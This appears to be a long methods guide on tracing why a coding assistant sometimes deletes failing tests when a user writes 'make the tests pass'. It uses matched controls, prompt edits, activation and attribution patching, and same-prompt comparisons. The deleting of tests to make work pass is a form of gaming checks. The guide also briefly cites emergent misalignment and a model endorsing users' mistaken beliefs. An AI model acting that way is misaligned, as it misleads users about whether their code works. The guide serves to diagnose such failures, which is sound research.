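Matching on a consequence of the failure can also distort the comparison. Suppose every deletion led to a complaint, so the engineer takes her controls from non-failing sessions in which the user also complained, perhaps about slow replies. If impatient users write the phrase more often and also complain more often, they will be overrepresented among her controls. If users complained in 10% of the non-failing sessions with the phrase and 2% of those without it, the phrase would occur in 52% of her controls instead of 18%, and the odds ratio would fall from 10.6 to 2.1. She couldn't correct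 this by adjusting for complaints, since every session in the comparison has one.

In *A simulation study on matched case-control designs*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2016) simulated nine causal roles that a matching variable could have, drawing 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls from a population of 100,000. Matching on something that both the exposure and the outcome affect, like the complaints, gave a biased estimate whether or not they adjusted for it. They concluded that matching was unnecessary if only the outcome affected the variable, so matching on a consequence of the outcome would not always be harmful. But the engineer could rarely be sure that the phrase had no influence on a consequence of the deletion, and she would gain nothing by matching on one.

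The engineer should not match prompts on a property that affects the exposure but has no separate effect on the failure. For example, one team might paste the phrase from a template, though its projects are no more prone to deletions than other teams' projects. Li and colleagues found that matching on such a variable created a bias, and that adjusting for the variable removed the bias but made the estimate less precise.

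The same property can belong to different groups depending on when she measures it. The length of the session so far is a confounder, but its total length is partly a consequence of the deletion, because a user who notices a missing test may stop work or spend an hour restoring it. Similarly, the tools available to the assistant are a confounder, but the tools it chose to use are a step on the path. If the user wrote the phrase in the opening message, everything after that message may be an effect of the phrase, including the session's length so far. One solution is to look for the phrase only in the latest user message and measure the session's length before that message.

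The sorting also depends on the exposure. Meisner, Mooney and Rabinowitz (2019), in *The curse of dimensionality*, point out that when one cause influences another, the first confounds the second's effect, and the second lies on the path from the first to the outcome. The same applies to the urgent instruction and the internal state that represents urgency. To find out whether the instruction leads to deletions, the engineer must let the state vary. If she asks instead whether the state leads to deletions, the instruction is a possible confounder, because it may produce both the state and, by some other route, the deletion. She then needs a different set of controls, matched to the failing sessions on whether they contain the instruction.

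Finally, she can't use matched controls to test whether the matched property matters. Once she has made long sessions equally common in both groups, she can't tell from comparing the groups whether long sessions lead to deletions. She can still test whether the phrase has a larger effect in long sessions than in short ones.

### When the two texts are too similar

Epidemiologists sometimes choose patients' relatives, partners or neighbours as controls because they share things with the patients that are hard to measure. But they may also share the exposure. Rothman (2006), in *Thrombosis after Travel*, discusses a study of blood clots after long journeys that used the patients' partners as controls. Partners tend to travel together, so in many couples both had made the journey or neither had. The researchers removed the resulting bias in their analysis, but these couples still provided no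 information about the effect of travel.

Meisner and colleagues encountered this in a study of contact with animals and childhood diarrhoea in western Kenya, which had 73 pairs of children matched on age, sex and neighbourhood. For many of the kinds of contact they examined, few pairs differed, and they suggest that the matching had weakened the study. For example, how families keep animals may depend on their village.

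Matching on text similarity can have a much stronger effect of this kind. Suppose the engineer matches each failure to the non-failing session whose latest user message is most similar. If the case's message contains "make the tests pass", the control's nearly always will too. She might then have only 10 discordant pairs instead of 100, where only the case has the phrase in 9 and only the control has it in 1. The ratio is still 9, but it would be 4 if a single pair had gone the other way. If she ignored the pairing and pooled the sessions, she would get a ratio of 1.2.

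The few discordant pairs may also be misleading. If the closest match to a message with the phrase is a control without it, that control may well contain a paraphrase, such as "get the tests green". If the paraphrase has the same effect on the assistant, the engineer is comparing two exposed sessions, and the phrase will seem to matter less than it does.

If she suspects a phrase, she can delete it from every message before measuring similarity or, better, compare only the parts of the text that describe the task, such as the error message and the name of the failing test. If she doesn't yet suspect a phrase, she should match on the task and the other confounders but let the wording of the instructions vary, because the cause may be in the wording.

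### How to match texts

Social scientists have worked on a closely related problem. In *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020) studied how censorship affects social media users in China. They looked for nearly identical posts by similar users, where censors had removed only one of the posts, and compared what happened to the two users afterwards. Censored users were more likely to be censored again, but they didn't write fewer posts.

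Unlike the engineer's design, this one matches by exposure, pairing censored users with uncensored ones. Such matching can prevent confounding by the matched properties. The engineer could likewise pair sessions that contain the phrase with similar sessions that don't, then compare how often each group ends in a deletion. But only about eight in 10,000 sessions with the phrase end in a deletion, so she would need tens of thousands of pairs, far too many to record activations for.

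The methods for measuring similarity are useful in both designs. Roberts and colleagues point out that matching on every word count would allow only texts that use the same words equally often. An investigator therefore needs a summary that keeps the confounders and drops most other details. Mozer and colleagues, in *Matching with Text Data* (2018), divide the work into choosing a numerical representation of the texts, choosing a distance measure, and applying a matching procedure. They found no established best practice for these choices, and different choices can lead to different conclusions.

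For coding sessions, the engineer can start by matching on metadata. She can require an exact match on programming language and available tools, which the log records reliably. For length, she can set a *caliper*, the largest difference she will accept, such as 20% of the case's length.

The requested task is harder to match because it exists only as text. Roberts and colleagues used a topic model, which describes each text as a mixture of topics based on the words it contains. By default, they count two texts as alike on a topic if it makes up more than a tenth of both or less than a tenth of both. Matched texts have to be alike on every topic, so the requirement becomes quite demanding when there are many topics. The method ignores length, which has to be matched separately if it is a confounder.

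A language model can also assign each request to one of a fixed list of tasks, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature or upgrading a library. The engineer should give it only the request. If she includes the rest of the session, the model may label the failing sessions "removing tests", and she would then be matching on the failure. She should also label a sample by hand to check how often her labels match the model's.

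Within a task, she can compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A caliper, or maximum distance between two embeddings, excludes poor matches. She then has good reason to draw the control at random from the sessions within the caliper instead of taking the closest, since the closest is the most likely to share the exposure.

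Roberts and colleagues also matched on how likely each text was to be censored, given its words. The engineer should be wary of doing the same with the estimated probability that a message contains the phrase. Mansournia and colleagues note that such scores, called propensity scores, can produce spurious results in case-control studies. Roberts and colleagues also found that, even in their own design, matching on the score alone may pair a post about a protest with one about pornography because the censors are equally likely to remove both.

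### Checking the matches

After matching, the engineer has to check that cases and controls are alike in the properties she matched on, which statisticians call checking *balance*. For metadata, she can simply compare the average length and the share of each programming language in the two groups.

For text, Roberts and colleagues see no reason to think that any one measure of balance is best, so they use several. After matching, they check whether the topics, and the words that had predicted censorship, are equally common in both groups. They also compare the texts using a measure that the matching procedure did not use. It is based on sequences of characters and picks up word order.

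The engineer can use most of this, but she can't require every word to balance. Roberts and colleagues knew their exposure and it was outside the text, while hers may be in the text. If "pass" is still more common in the failing sessions after matching, that difference may be what she is looking for. Before she looks at the differences, she should therefore use the sorting above to decide which properties have to balance.

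Roberts and colleagues also recommend reading the matched texts side by side to check whether the summary has lost an important distinction, such as that between a protest and a parade, or whether the matching is too permissive. A coding assistant's log might contain pairs in which both users asked the assistant to fix a failing test, but one test was wrong and the other was right. Deleting the wrong test may have been reasonable, so the engineer would want to know about such pairs before looking for a cause inside the model.

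Some failures will have no acceptable control. If 30 of the 200 have no control within the calipers, her results apply only to the other 170, and she should report how the 30 differ. They might be the longest sessions, for example, in which the assistant deletes tests for other reasons. Widening the calipers would bring more failures into the comparison but make the pairs less alike.

### Tight or loose matching

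Tight matching matters more for comparing activations than for comparing phrases. A model's activations reflect nearly everything in its context, including the programming language, the file names and the style of the comments. If any of these differs between the groups, it can change the activations, and with 200 cases the engineer can't adjust for all of them afterwards. Tight matching also lets her hold constant things she has no measure of. The closest equivalent to a sibling is another session on the same project, which shares its code, its test suite and its developers' habits.

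Loose categories can also leave confounding behind. Mansournia and colleagues observe that the risk of some cancers changes considerably even within a five-year age group, so two people in the same group may not be comparable. They recommend that researchers who match in categories also adjust for where each person falls within the category. If "long" covers everything above 50,000 tokens, the failing sessions in that group may still be much longer than their controls, so the engineer can also adjust for each session's actual length.

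The main argument for loose matching is that mistakes are easier to correct. If an investigator adjusts for a variable and later realises it was a step on the causal path, she can quickly drop it from the analysis. If she has matched on it, she needs new controls and new runs of the model. Tight matching also excludes more failures, and each additional matched property makes it more likely that the two sessions in a pair share the exposure. For example, sessions on the same project are often by the same user, who probably gives similar instructions each time.

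Mansournia and colleagues advise researchers to use matching with great caution. They suggest that it is often most practical to match on age, sex and perhaps one more important confounder that has many possible values and would be difficult to adjust for, such as neighbourhood or occupation. For the coding assistant, that might mean matching on session length, programming language and perhaps the requested task, and adjusting for weaker confounders.

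The engineer can also compare the same failures with a loosely matched set of controls and a tightly matched one. If an SAE latent stands out only against the loose controls, the tight matching has probably held constant something related to it. If that is a confounder, such as the kind of project, the latent was a false lead. If it is the exposure itself or a step between the exposure and the failure, the latent may be part of the cause, and the tight matching has hidden it. To tell which, she has to look at what the tightly matched pairs share that the loosely matched pairs don't.

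## How is a failing prompt edited to test what caused the failure?

Even well-matched sessions from the log differ in ways the engineer hasn't recorded. She can get a closer comparison by editing a copy of a failing session.

Suppose the last message in one of the failing sessions was "The date parser fails on leap years. The log is attached below. Make the tests pass," and the assistant then deleted the test.

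1. She writes down one suspected cause, here that the user demands passing tests instead of asking for a repair.
2. She changes only that, replacing "Make the tests pass" with "Please fix the parser".
3. She checks that both versions have the same number of tokens, so that every later word has the same position in both.
4. She runs each version 100 times from the same point in the session and counts the deletions.
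5. If the failure rate changes, she keeps the pair and compares the model's activations on the two versions. If it doesn't, the pair can't help her find out how the phrase works.

Any change to a prompt may alter what the model does, so she also needs an edit of about the same size that shouldn't matter. Her third version keeps the phrase and rewords the sentence about the log.

| Version | Deletions in 100 runs |
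| --- | --- |
| Original message | 40 |
| "Please fix the parser" instead of "Make the tests pass" | 10 |
| "See the attached log below" instead of "The log is attached below" | 37 |

Replacing the phrase prevented most of the deletions, but the harmless rewording made no clear difference. If the rewording had also cut the deletions to 15, she would have learned that almost any edit prevents this failure.

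The original phrase still might not be to blame. "Please fix the parser" tells the assistant to repair the code, and that instruction may have prevented deletions even if the original phrase didn't cause them. She should try several replacements, including a neutral one such as "Can you help me?", to see whether they all have a similar effect. She can also insert the original phrase into sessions that ended in a repair and check whether deletions appear.

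The pairs she sets aside at the last step still count as results. If the edit changes the failure rate in only 50 of the 140 failing sessions that contain the phrase, any statement about how often the phrase matters should include the other 90. Some pairs will also pass by chance. If both versions have a true failure rate of 40% and she runs each 30 times, the edited version will show at least six fewer deletions in about 7% of pairs, or about 10 of 140. With 100 runs each, the equivalent drop of at least 20 deletions would occur by chance in fewer than one of the 140. She can rerun the pairs that pass and estimate the change from the new runs alone.

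### Keeping the two versions aligned

The token count matters because investigators usually compare activations position by position. If the edit adds a token to the message, every later token moves one position, and an investigator will compare the activation for "parser" in one version with the activation for a full stop in the other.

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that checks whether the two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens. It can add neutral tokens to the shorter prompt, but by default it drops pairs of unequal length, because misaligned pairs can make model components look important when they aren't. In a test on 334 pairs of harmful and benign requests, the library kept 265. An engineer who loses a fifth of her pairs should check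 whether the dropped pairs differ from the rest, or reword the edits until the lengths match.

The library also grades a set of pairs green, yellow or red before the user runs any computation to find a mechanism. Among other things, it checks that the answer is a single token, that the model gives the expected answer often enough, that the two prompts lead to clearly different scores for the possible answers, and that the set contains no duplicates. In studies of how a model does something well, the expected answer is the correct one, so an engineer studying a failure has to reverse the roles and treat the deletion as the expected answer. When Seth and colleagues looked for the components behind refusals, they similarly used the harmful request as the clean prompt because it was the one that produced a refusal.

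CircuitKIT can write some edits itself. For the engineer's main edit, which is meant to change the answer, it can swap a name for another of the same kind or reverse who does what to whom. For her control edit, which should not change the answer, it can paraphrase the prompt or add an irrelevant sentence. If she used a paraphrase as her main edit and the answer stayed the same, she would have nothing to trace, and the library warns users about this. The automatic edits rely on recognisable names and grammar, and Seth and colleagues say the library may find nothing to change in safety-relevant prompts. They recommend that users supply the edited versions of those prompts themselves.

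### Patching in both directions

The runs show that the phrase matters in this session, but not what it does inside the model. To find out, the engineer can use activation patching, which means copying a single activation from the run on one version of the prompt into the run on the other.

Each layer of a typical language model contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. An investigator can patch, or replace, the output of one head, the output of one MLP, or the whole residual stream at a given layer and position.

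The engineer can also patch in either direction. Putting an activation from the failing run into the edited run shows whether that activation is enough to restore the deletion. Putting an activation from the edited run into the failing run shows whether the deletion depended on the activation she replaced. Nanda explains that the two results can differ. They might, for example, if the phrase produces two internal states, A and B, and the engineer patches only A.

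| What the deletion requires | A from the failing run into the edited run | A from the edited run into the failing run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both A and B | No deletion | Deletion stops |
| Either A or B | Deletion returns | Deletion continues |

If she patched in only one direction, she could miss A in one of these two cases. Nanda considers restoring a behaviour with an activation much stronger evidence than stopping the behaviour by replacing that activation, because there are many uninteresting ways to break something. For example, a patch that confuses the assistant would also stop it from deleting the test.

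A patch that fails to stop the deletion is also hard to interpret. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads do little until another head is damaged, then take over its function. If the coding assistant has similar backups, the engineer could replace an activation that led to the deletion and see no effect.

Letting the model finish its work after every patch takes a lot of computation, so researchers often measure the effect on the next token alone. The engineer finds the point at which the assistant chooses between deleting the test and editing the code. There she takes the logit of the token that begins a deletion and subtracts the logit of the token that begins an edit. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.) To compare patches across pairs, she then calculates a normalised effect:

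(patched − edited) / (failing − edited)

Suppose the logit difference is 2.0 in the failing run and −1.0 in the edited run. A researcher patches one activation from the failing run into the edited run, and the difference rises to 0.5. The normalised effect is (0.5 + 1.0) / (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.5, so the patch closes half of the gap between the two runs. A value of 0 would mean the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 would mean it closed the whole gap.

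The activation doesn't necessarily carry half of the mechanism, because a patch that merely disrupted the model could also produce a partial score. Such a patch might make the two tokens' logits equal, so their difference would be 0 and the formula would give 0.33. Nanda notes that when the two runs have equal and opposite scores, setting every logit to zero gives 50%. The engineer should therefore check that the patched model still ranks both deleting and editing well above unrelated actions.

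When she instead patches activations from the edited run into the failing run, the same formula starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the failure disappears. If a patch lowers the failing run's score from 2.0 to 1.4 and the result is 0.8, the patch has removed a fifth of the gap between the two runs. If the two runs have nearly the same score, the denominator is close to zero and the result is meaningless, so CircuitKIT reports it as invalid. This is another reason to keep only pairs in which the edit had an effect.

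*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares several ways of measuring the effect and recommends the logit difference over probability. If the edited run has a 3% chance of a deletion, a component that holds deletions back can lower that chance by three percentage points at most, so the engineer would probably overlook it. Zhang and Nanda saw this happen in GPT-2 small, on sentences about John and Mary like those that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used. Measuring by probability revealed only one of the two heads that earlier research had found to work against the right answer, while the logit difference revealed both. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise both scores equally, such as a head that makes the assistant more likely to touch any file.

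### Estimating a patch from a gradient

When there are too many activations to patch one by one, the engineer can turn to attribution patching. For a patch from the failing run into the edited run, the estimate is

effect ≈ (a_failing − a_edited) · g

where the two a's are the values of the same activation in the two runs, and g is the gradient of the score in the edited run, with one entry for each number in the activation. The dot means that the engineer multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

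Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 1) in the failing run and (1, 2) in the edited run, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2). Subtracting the edited activation from the failing one gives (2, −1), so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.2 = 0.8. Dividing by the gap of 3.0 between the two runs gives a normalised effect of about 0.27.

The formula is a linear approximation, so it is most accurate when the patch makes a small change. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it matched real patches well for individual heads and most layers, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP. He attributes the poor matches partly to a step that rescales the residual stream. Because of this step, the effect of a change depends on its size relative to everything else in the stream, so a patch that replaces the whole stream is never small.

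The estimate can also be close to zero when the real effect is large. If a small change in the activation barely affects the score but a large one would, the gradient is near zero and the component looks unimportant. Missing a component is worse than a false alarm, because the engineer will catch a false alarm when she tries the actual patch.

A common remedy is to calculate the gradient at several points between the two runs and average the results. Seth and colleagues recommend a version of this as CircuitKIT's default. They compared single and averaged gradients in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, on a task like the one with John and Mary. They used each method to select the most important 70% of individual units, then replaced the other units' activity with their activity on the corrupted prompt. The units selected with a single gradient preserved 89% of the original effect, and those selected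 with averaged gradients preserved all of it.

### Replacing words or adding noise

The engineer could also have corrupted the phrase by adding random noise to it, as Meng and colleagues did with the names of landmarks. This avoids having to find a replacement phrase of the right length. But the noise produces inputs that never occurred in the model's training, and these may affect its output in ways unrelated to the missing information.

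Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacement on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the landmark's name and then restored MLP activations in GPT-2 XL. When they used noise, the effect of restoring activations peaked clearly around layer 16. When they substituted a similar landmark, the peak was between a fifth and a half as high and hardly stood out. They don't claim that the noise result is wrong, and replacement gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

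Zhang and Nanda found better evidence against adding noise in the sentences about John and Mary. Certain heads in GPT-2 small attend to the right name and copy it into the answer. On ordinary sentences, they gave that name 58% of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the other name, the heads attended in the same way but with the roles of the names switched. When they added noise to it instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the activations that normally direct these heads brought back the full logit difference after replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently disturbed the mechanism as well as removing information.

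They recommend replacing words, and using noise only when no replacement of equal length exists. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and patched only from the clean run into the corrupted one. The edits that CircuitKIT describes all swap, add or rearrange words, which is consistent with their advice. The choice of words to replace also affects which components patching identifies.

Setting activations to zero raises a similar problem. To study refusals, Seth and colleagues kept the 256 components of Qwen2.5 1.5B that seemed most important and replaced the activations of the other 108 with those from benign requests. On a scale where 1 is the full model's tendency to refuse harmful requests and 0 is its tendency to refuse benign ones, the edited model scored 0.85. When they set the other 108 components to zero instead, it scored −2.61, so it was less inclined to refuse harmful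 requests than the full model was to refuse benign ones. An engineer who saw only the second result might think that the selected components encourage compliance.

### Checking that the patch carries the cause

Even a patch from a well-made pair may change the output simply because it disturbs the model. Ma and Rui (2026) tested for this in *Where's the Plan?*, a study of how language models plan rhymes. They gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and had them write the second. A parallel prompt ended in "fear" instead. The researchers replaced the activation for "fright" with the one for "fear" and counted how many of the sampled second lines rhymed with "fear".

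At the best layer, 96% of the lines by Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme, as did 90% of those by Qwen3 32B. The researchers then replaced the same activation with zeros, or with an activation from a sentence about warm weather and singing birds. In both cases almost no lines switched, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval never exceeded 17%. The patch therefore worked because of what the activation for "fear" contained.

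These controls are easier to pass in Ma and Rui's study than they would be in the engineer's. A disrupted model is unlikely to rhyme with "fear" by accident, but it could easily fail to delete a test. If the deletions stop when she puts an activation from the edited run into the failing run, she should also try the zeros and the unrelated sentence. If those stop the deletions too, she has learned little about the phrase. A better donor may be another failing session in which the user wrote the same phrase. Its activation comes from a different context but should still carry the suspected cause, so the deletions should continue.

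### Two different logged sessions

The engineer usually can't patch between a failing session and a matched session from the log because their tokens don't line up. Token 412 might be part of an error message in one and a user's greeting in the other. Even where the words match, the activations reflect different histories, so a patch would carry over the other session's file names, code and programming language along with whatever prevented the deletion. The size of the difference is also a problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow as the gap between the original and patched activations widens.

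The best substitute is usually an edited copy of the failing session. The engineer uses the logged control to decide what to change. For example, if the user in the control asked for a repair, the engineer edits the copy so that its user asks for one too.

If she has to patch between sessions, she can line them up at their formatting markers and patch only there. Every session has these markers, which show where a user's message ends and where the assistant's turn or a tool call begins. Ma and Rui similarly counted positions from the line break at the end of the first line, because some models treat the comma and the line break as one token and others as two.

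A shared position may be convenient to patch even if the model doesn't use the information there. In the largest model of each of three families, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. But of the 14 models they tested, only Gemma 3 27B often switched rhymes when they patched there, with a peak of 63% averaged over five pairs of prompts. The others relied on the rhyming word itself. So if a patch at the start of the assistant's turn has no effect, the engineer should try other positions before ruling out the difference she is studying.

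Pooled latents need no alignment. The engineer takes a stretch of text that every session has, such as the last user message, and reduces each SAE latent to its average or maximum over that stretch. She can then compare cases with controls of any length, but message length affects both measures. A latent with a value of 6 on three tokens and 0 on the rest averages 0.6 over a message of 30 tokens and 0.06 over one of 300. Its maximum is 6 in both, but a latent has more chances to reach a high value by accident in a longer message. She should therefore match cases and controls on message length whichever measure she uses.

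Pooling only identifies latents that may have caused the failure. To test one, the researcher can rerun the failing session with the latent's activation lowered on the tokens where it was active. A latent that separates the failing and non-failing groups may still fail this test, as the latent for "keys" did in GPT-2 small.

### Long sessions and gradual failures

Zhang and Nanda's prompts, like Ma and Rui's, were only a sentence or two long. A coding session may contain hundreds of messages and tool results, many of which result from earlier ones. If the user wrote "make the tests pass" in the opening message and the assistant deleted a test at its 40th action, an engineer who edits that message has to decide what to do with the 39 actions in between.

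She can change the phrase and keep everything after it the same, so that the two versions stay aligned and she can patch between them. But this tests only whether the phrase still has a direct effect at action 40, after the assistant has already acted on it. At action 5, the assistant may have written "Plan: get all tests passing" in its notes. Those notes are still in the edited version and may be enough to cause the deletion.

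Alternatively, she can change the phrase and let the assistant continue from there. This measures the phrase's total effect, but it requires a working copy of the project, and the two sessions will soon differ too much for patching. Doing both is worthwhile. If the failure rate falls from 40% to 35% when she keeps the later messages and to 10% when she doesn't, most of the phrase's effect comes from how it changes the steps between it and the failure. She can then edit the notes at action 5 as a separate suspected cause.

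A researcher can narrow the search by restarting the original session from several points and measuring the failure rate from each. Suppose the assistant deletes a test in 3% of runs restarted from action 20, 4% from action 30 and 38% from action 32. Something at action 30 or 31 probably matters, perhaps an error message the assistant had just read. The researcher can then make an edited counterpart of that message and patch over a few hundred tokens instead of the whole session.

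The cause may also be spread over many tokens. If ten messages each convey a little urgency, removing one may change nothing because the other nine are enough to cause the failure. In that case, the investigator should first edit all ten together. If the failure rate falls, she can restore them in groups to see how many it takes to raise the rate again. A cause can also be spread over several components inside the model. Ma and Rui found that patching any single attention head at the line break in Gemma 3 27B had no measurable effect, but patching five heads together switched the rhyme in 46% of lines.

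Other failures can't be measured at a single token. A summary of the test results may mislead by leaving something out, which a logit difference at one position won't capture. The engineer can instead generate, for example, 20 complete answers after each patch and have a classifier or a person count how many are misleading. Ma and Rui used the same number of samples to measure rhymes in whole lines. Generating complete answers takes far more computation than measuring a logit difference. Patching 60 layers at 10 positions, with 20 answers per patch, requires 12,000 answers for a single pair of prompts. She could also write one misleading and one accurate summary and compare the total log probability that the model assigns to each. This requires no sampling, so she can use it to find promising patches and then check those with complete answers.

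### Patches that use a dormant pathway

An activation usually contains many things at once, so researchers often patch only part of it. They choose a direction that might represent something like urgency and replace the activation's component along that direction with the one from the other run, leaving the rest unchanged. Often a program finds the direction by searching for the one that changes the output most effectively. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce exactly the expected output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

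A tiny network, which they devised as an illustration, shows how. It has three internal units, H1, H2 and H3. For an input x, their values are x, 0 and x, and the network calculates

output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

so it simply returns x. H1 changes with the input but has no influence on the output. H2 could influence the output, but it is always 0. Only H3 does any work.

An investigator could patch the run with input 1, where the units are (1, 0, 1), from the run with input 5, where they are (5, 0, 5), only along the direction that combines H1 and H2 in equal parts. The two runs differ by 4 in H1 and by 0 in H2, and the patch spreads that difference over both, so the units become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. H3 hasn't changed, and no real input ever sets H2 to 2, but an investigator who looked only at the output would think she had found where the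 network carries its input.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found it in GPT-2 small. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that represents which of two names comes first in a sentence like those about John and Mary. Patching along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot influence the model's output, the reduction was only 13.5%, although that part should have made no difference. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly increased the preference for the right name. A direction they found in the residual stream passed the same tests, with reductions of 140.7% for the direction, 127.5% without the disconnected part and 123.6% for the whole stream. (A reduction of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name.)

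Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects it describes are facts about how networks represent information, which good methods should reveal. They also argue that sound explanations can fail the test. In the tiny network, patching H3 alone is plainly correct and raises the output from 1 to 5. When the part of that direction that can't affect the output is removed, the patch raises the output only to 1.8.

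That last result depends on the length of the part of the direction that remains, which is shorter than the original. Wu and colleagues use it at this reduced length, but note that Makelov and colleagues rescale it to full length in their code. Rescaling brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the drop even larger. Rescaling also brings the output back to 5 for the direction that combines H1 and H2, so the rescaled test doesn't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, and the example doesn't settle the argument.

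Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the experiment on names. The direction in the MLP layer reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of sentences, which they regard as a failure to find anything. However, Makelov and colleagues also searched GPT-2 XL for directions that change a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Many of those patches changed the model's answer, while patching the entire MLP layer did almost nothing. Geiger is an author of both papers, so the two sides may not disagree much.

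An engineer who wants to explain a logged failure needs to know whether the pathway was active at the time. A pathway that was dormant when the assistant deleted the test can't have caused the deletion, even if a patch can make the pathway cause one. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream and checking more than the final output. The engineer can also patch the whole activation to see whether the effect persists.

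Later research extends the concern to other interventions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as a part of a model that is inactive on natural inputs in a given context but affects behaviour during an intervention. Some departures from natural activity are harmless, but those the paper calls pernicious can lead to false claims about how the model works. To test how well investigators can detect pernicious departures, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds to a real model pathways that have no effect on the test prompts. Because the researchers know which interventions are misleading, they can score detection methods.

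The software library *reward-lens* already includes a simple check that measures how far a patched activation lies from that component's usual values. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the values normally vary and how they vary together. By default, the check flags distances above 2. It treats a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference between the two runs, and as possibly spurious otherwise.

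Unless the software rescales the distance, that threshold will flag almost every activation, patched or not, because the typical Mahalanobis distance for a list of 768 normally distributed numbers is about 28, the square root of 768. The engineer can choose a better threshold by measuring the distances of unpatched activations in ordinary coding sessions.

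## Can one prompt serve as its own control?

When the engineer ran the message about the date parser 100 times, the assistant deleted the test in 40 runs and repaired the code in the other 60. So far she has compared those runs with runs of an edited message, but she can also compare the deletions with the repairs. If she labels every completion by the same rule, she can match deletions with repairs in same-prompt pairs.

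Same-prompt pairs remove false leads like the feature in GPT-2 small that Moghadasi and Ghaderi traced to the word "keys", because the word appears in both halves of a pair or in neither. However, sentences with "the keys" did fail more often, and same-prompt pairs would have hidden that too.

### The case-crossover study

Comparing drivers who had accidents with the same drivers at other times is a case-crossover study, a design Maclure introduced in 1991. Suppose a man has a heart attack on Tuesday morning, an hour after shovelling snow. Researchers ask whether he was also exerting himself at that time on Monday. His genes and smoking were the same on both days, so they can't explain why the heart attack came on Tuesday. According to Columbia Public Health's *Case-Crossover Study Design*, researchers usually compare the two periods with conditional logistic regression, as in a matched case-control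 study.

Maclure and Mittleman (2000) reviewed the first decade of such studies and found that the design works best when the exposure is intermittent, its effect is immediate and short-lived, and the outcome is abrupt. Shovelling snow fits this description, but a lifetime of smoking doesn't, because the man was a smoker on both days.

Like the man's genes, a prompt's fixed properties cancel out in a same-prompt pair, but they can still change how strongly another factor affects the outcome. Columbia Public Health gives the example of whether physical activity is more likely to trigger a heart attack in people with high blood pressure. The engineer could ask whether an internal state raises the chance of a deletion more in long sessions than in short ones.

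But the analogy fails for the exposure. The man shovelled snow on only one of the two days, whereas "Make the tests pass" is in both runs. Both runs also share any internal state that the phrase produces while the model reads the prompt, because the model computes the same activations on the prompt each time. In this respect the phrase is like the man's lifetime of smoking. The two runs start to differ only when the model draws a different token at random.

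The nearest equivalent to shovelling snow is therefore something the assistant writes at the start of its completion. Suppose it begins by calling the test outdated in 36 of the 100 runs and deletes the test in 30 of those, compared with 10 of the other 64. The failure rate is 83% after that opening and 16% after other openings. In a log, confounding could explain this difference, because sessions in which the assistant calls a test outdated may differ in other ways. Here the prompt is fixed and the model samples the opening at random, much as a clinical trial randomly assigns patients to treatments, so the difference is an effect of how the completion began.

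The same reasoning doesn't apply to a remark halfway through a run, because an earlier sentence may have led separately to both the remark and the deletion. To test such a remark, the engineer can restart the run just before it, sample many continuations, and compare those that contain the remark with those that don't.

### Attribution on a shared prompt

Comparing openings doesn't explain why the model was inclined to write them. In two studies at OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used same-prompt pairs to look for causes inside the model, as reported in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. The first study used a model that was further trained on inaccurate health information and then misbehaved on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It gave both acceptable and misaligned answers to some prompts, which supplied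 35 pairs. The second study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

Their sparse autoencoder had about two million latents, too many to test one by one, so they used a gradient-based estimate, as in attribution patching. A same-prompt pair has no second prompt to supply a replacement activation, so they estimated what would happen if they replaced the latent's part of the activation with its average over a large set of prompts. For one latent at one token of the prompt, the attribution is

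δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation at that token, ā is the average activation, and d is the latent's direction. The product (a − ā) · d measures how far the activation is above average in that direction. The gradient g describes how the completion's loss changes with the activation. Less probable completions have higher loss, so if g · d is negative, strengthening the latent lowers the loss and makes the completion more likely. The leading minus sign makes the attribution positive when the latent is above average and supports the completion.

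The researchers calculated δ for the failing and non-failing completions, then subtracted the non-failing value from the failing one. Invented numbers for the coding assistant illustrate the effect.

| Latent | (a − ā) · d | g · d, deletion | g · d, repair | δ, deletion | δ, repair | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Python code | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
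| Sarcasm | 0 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

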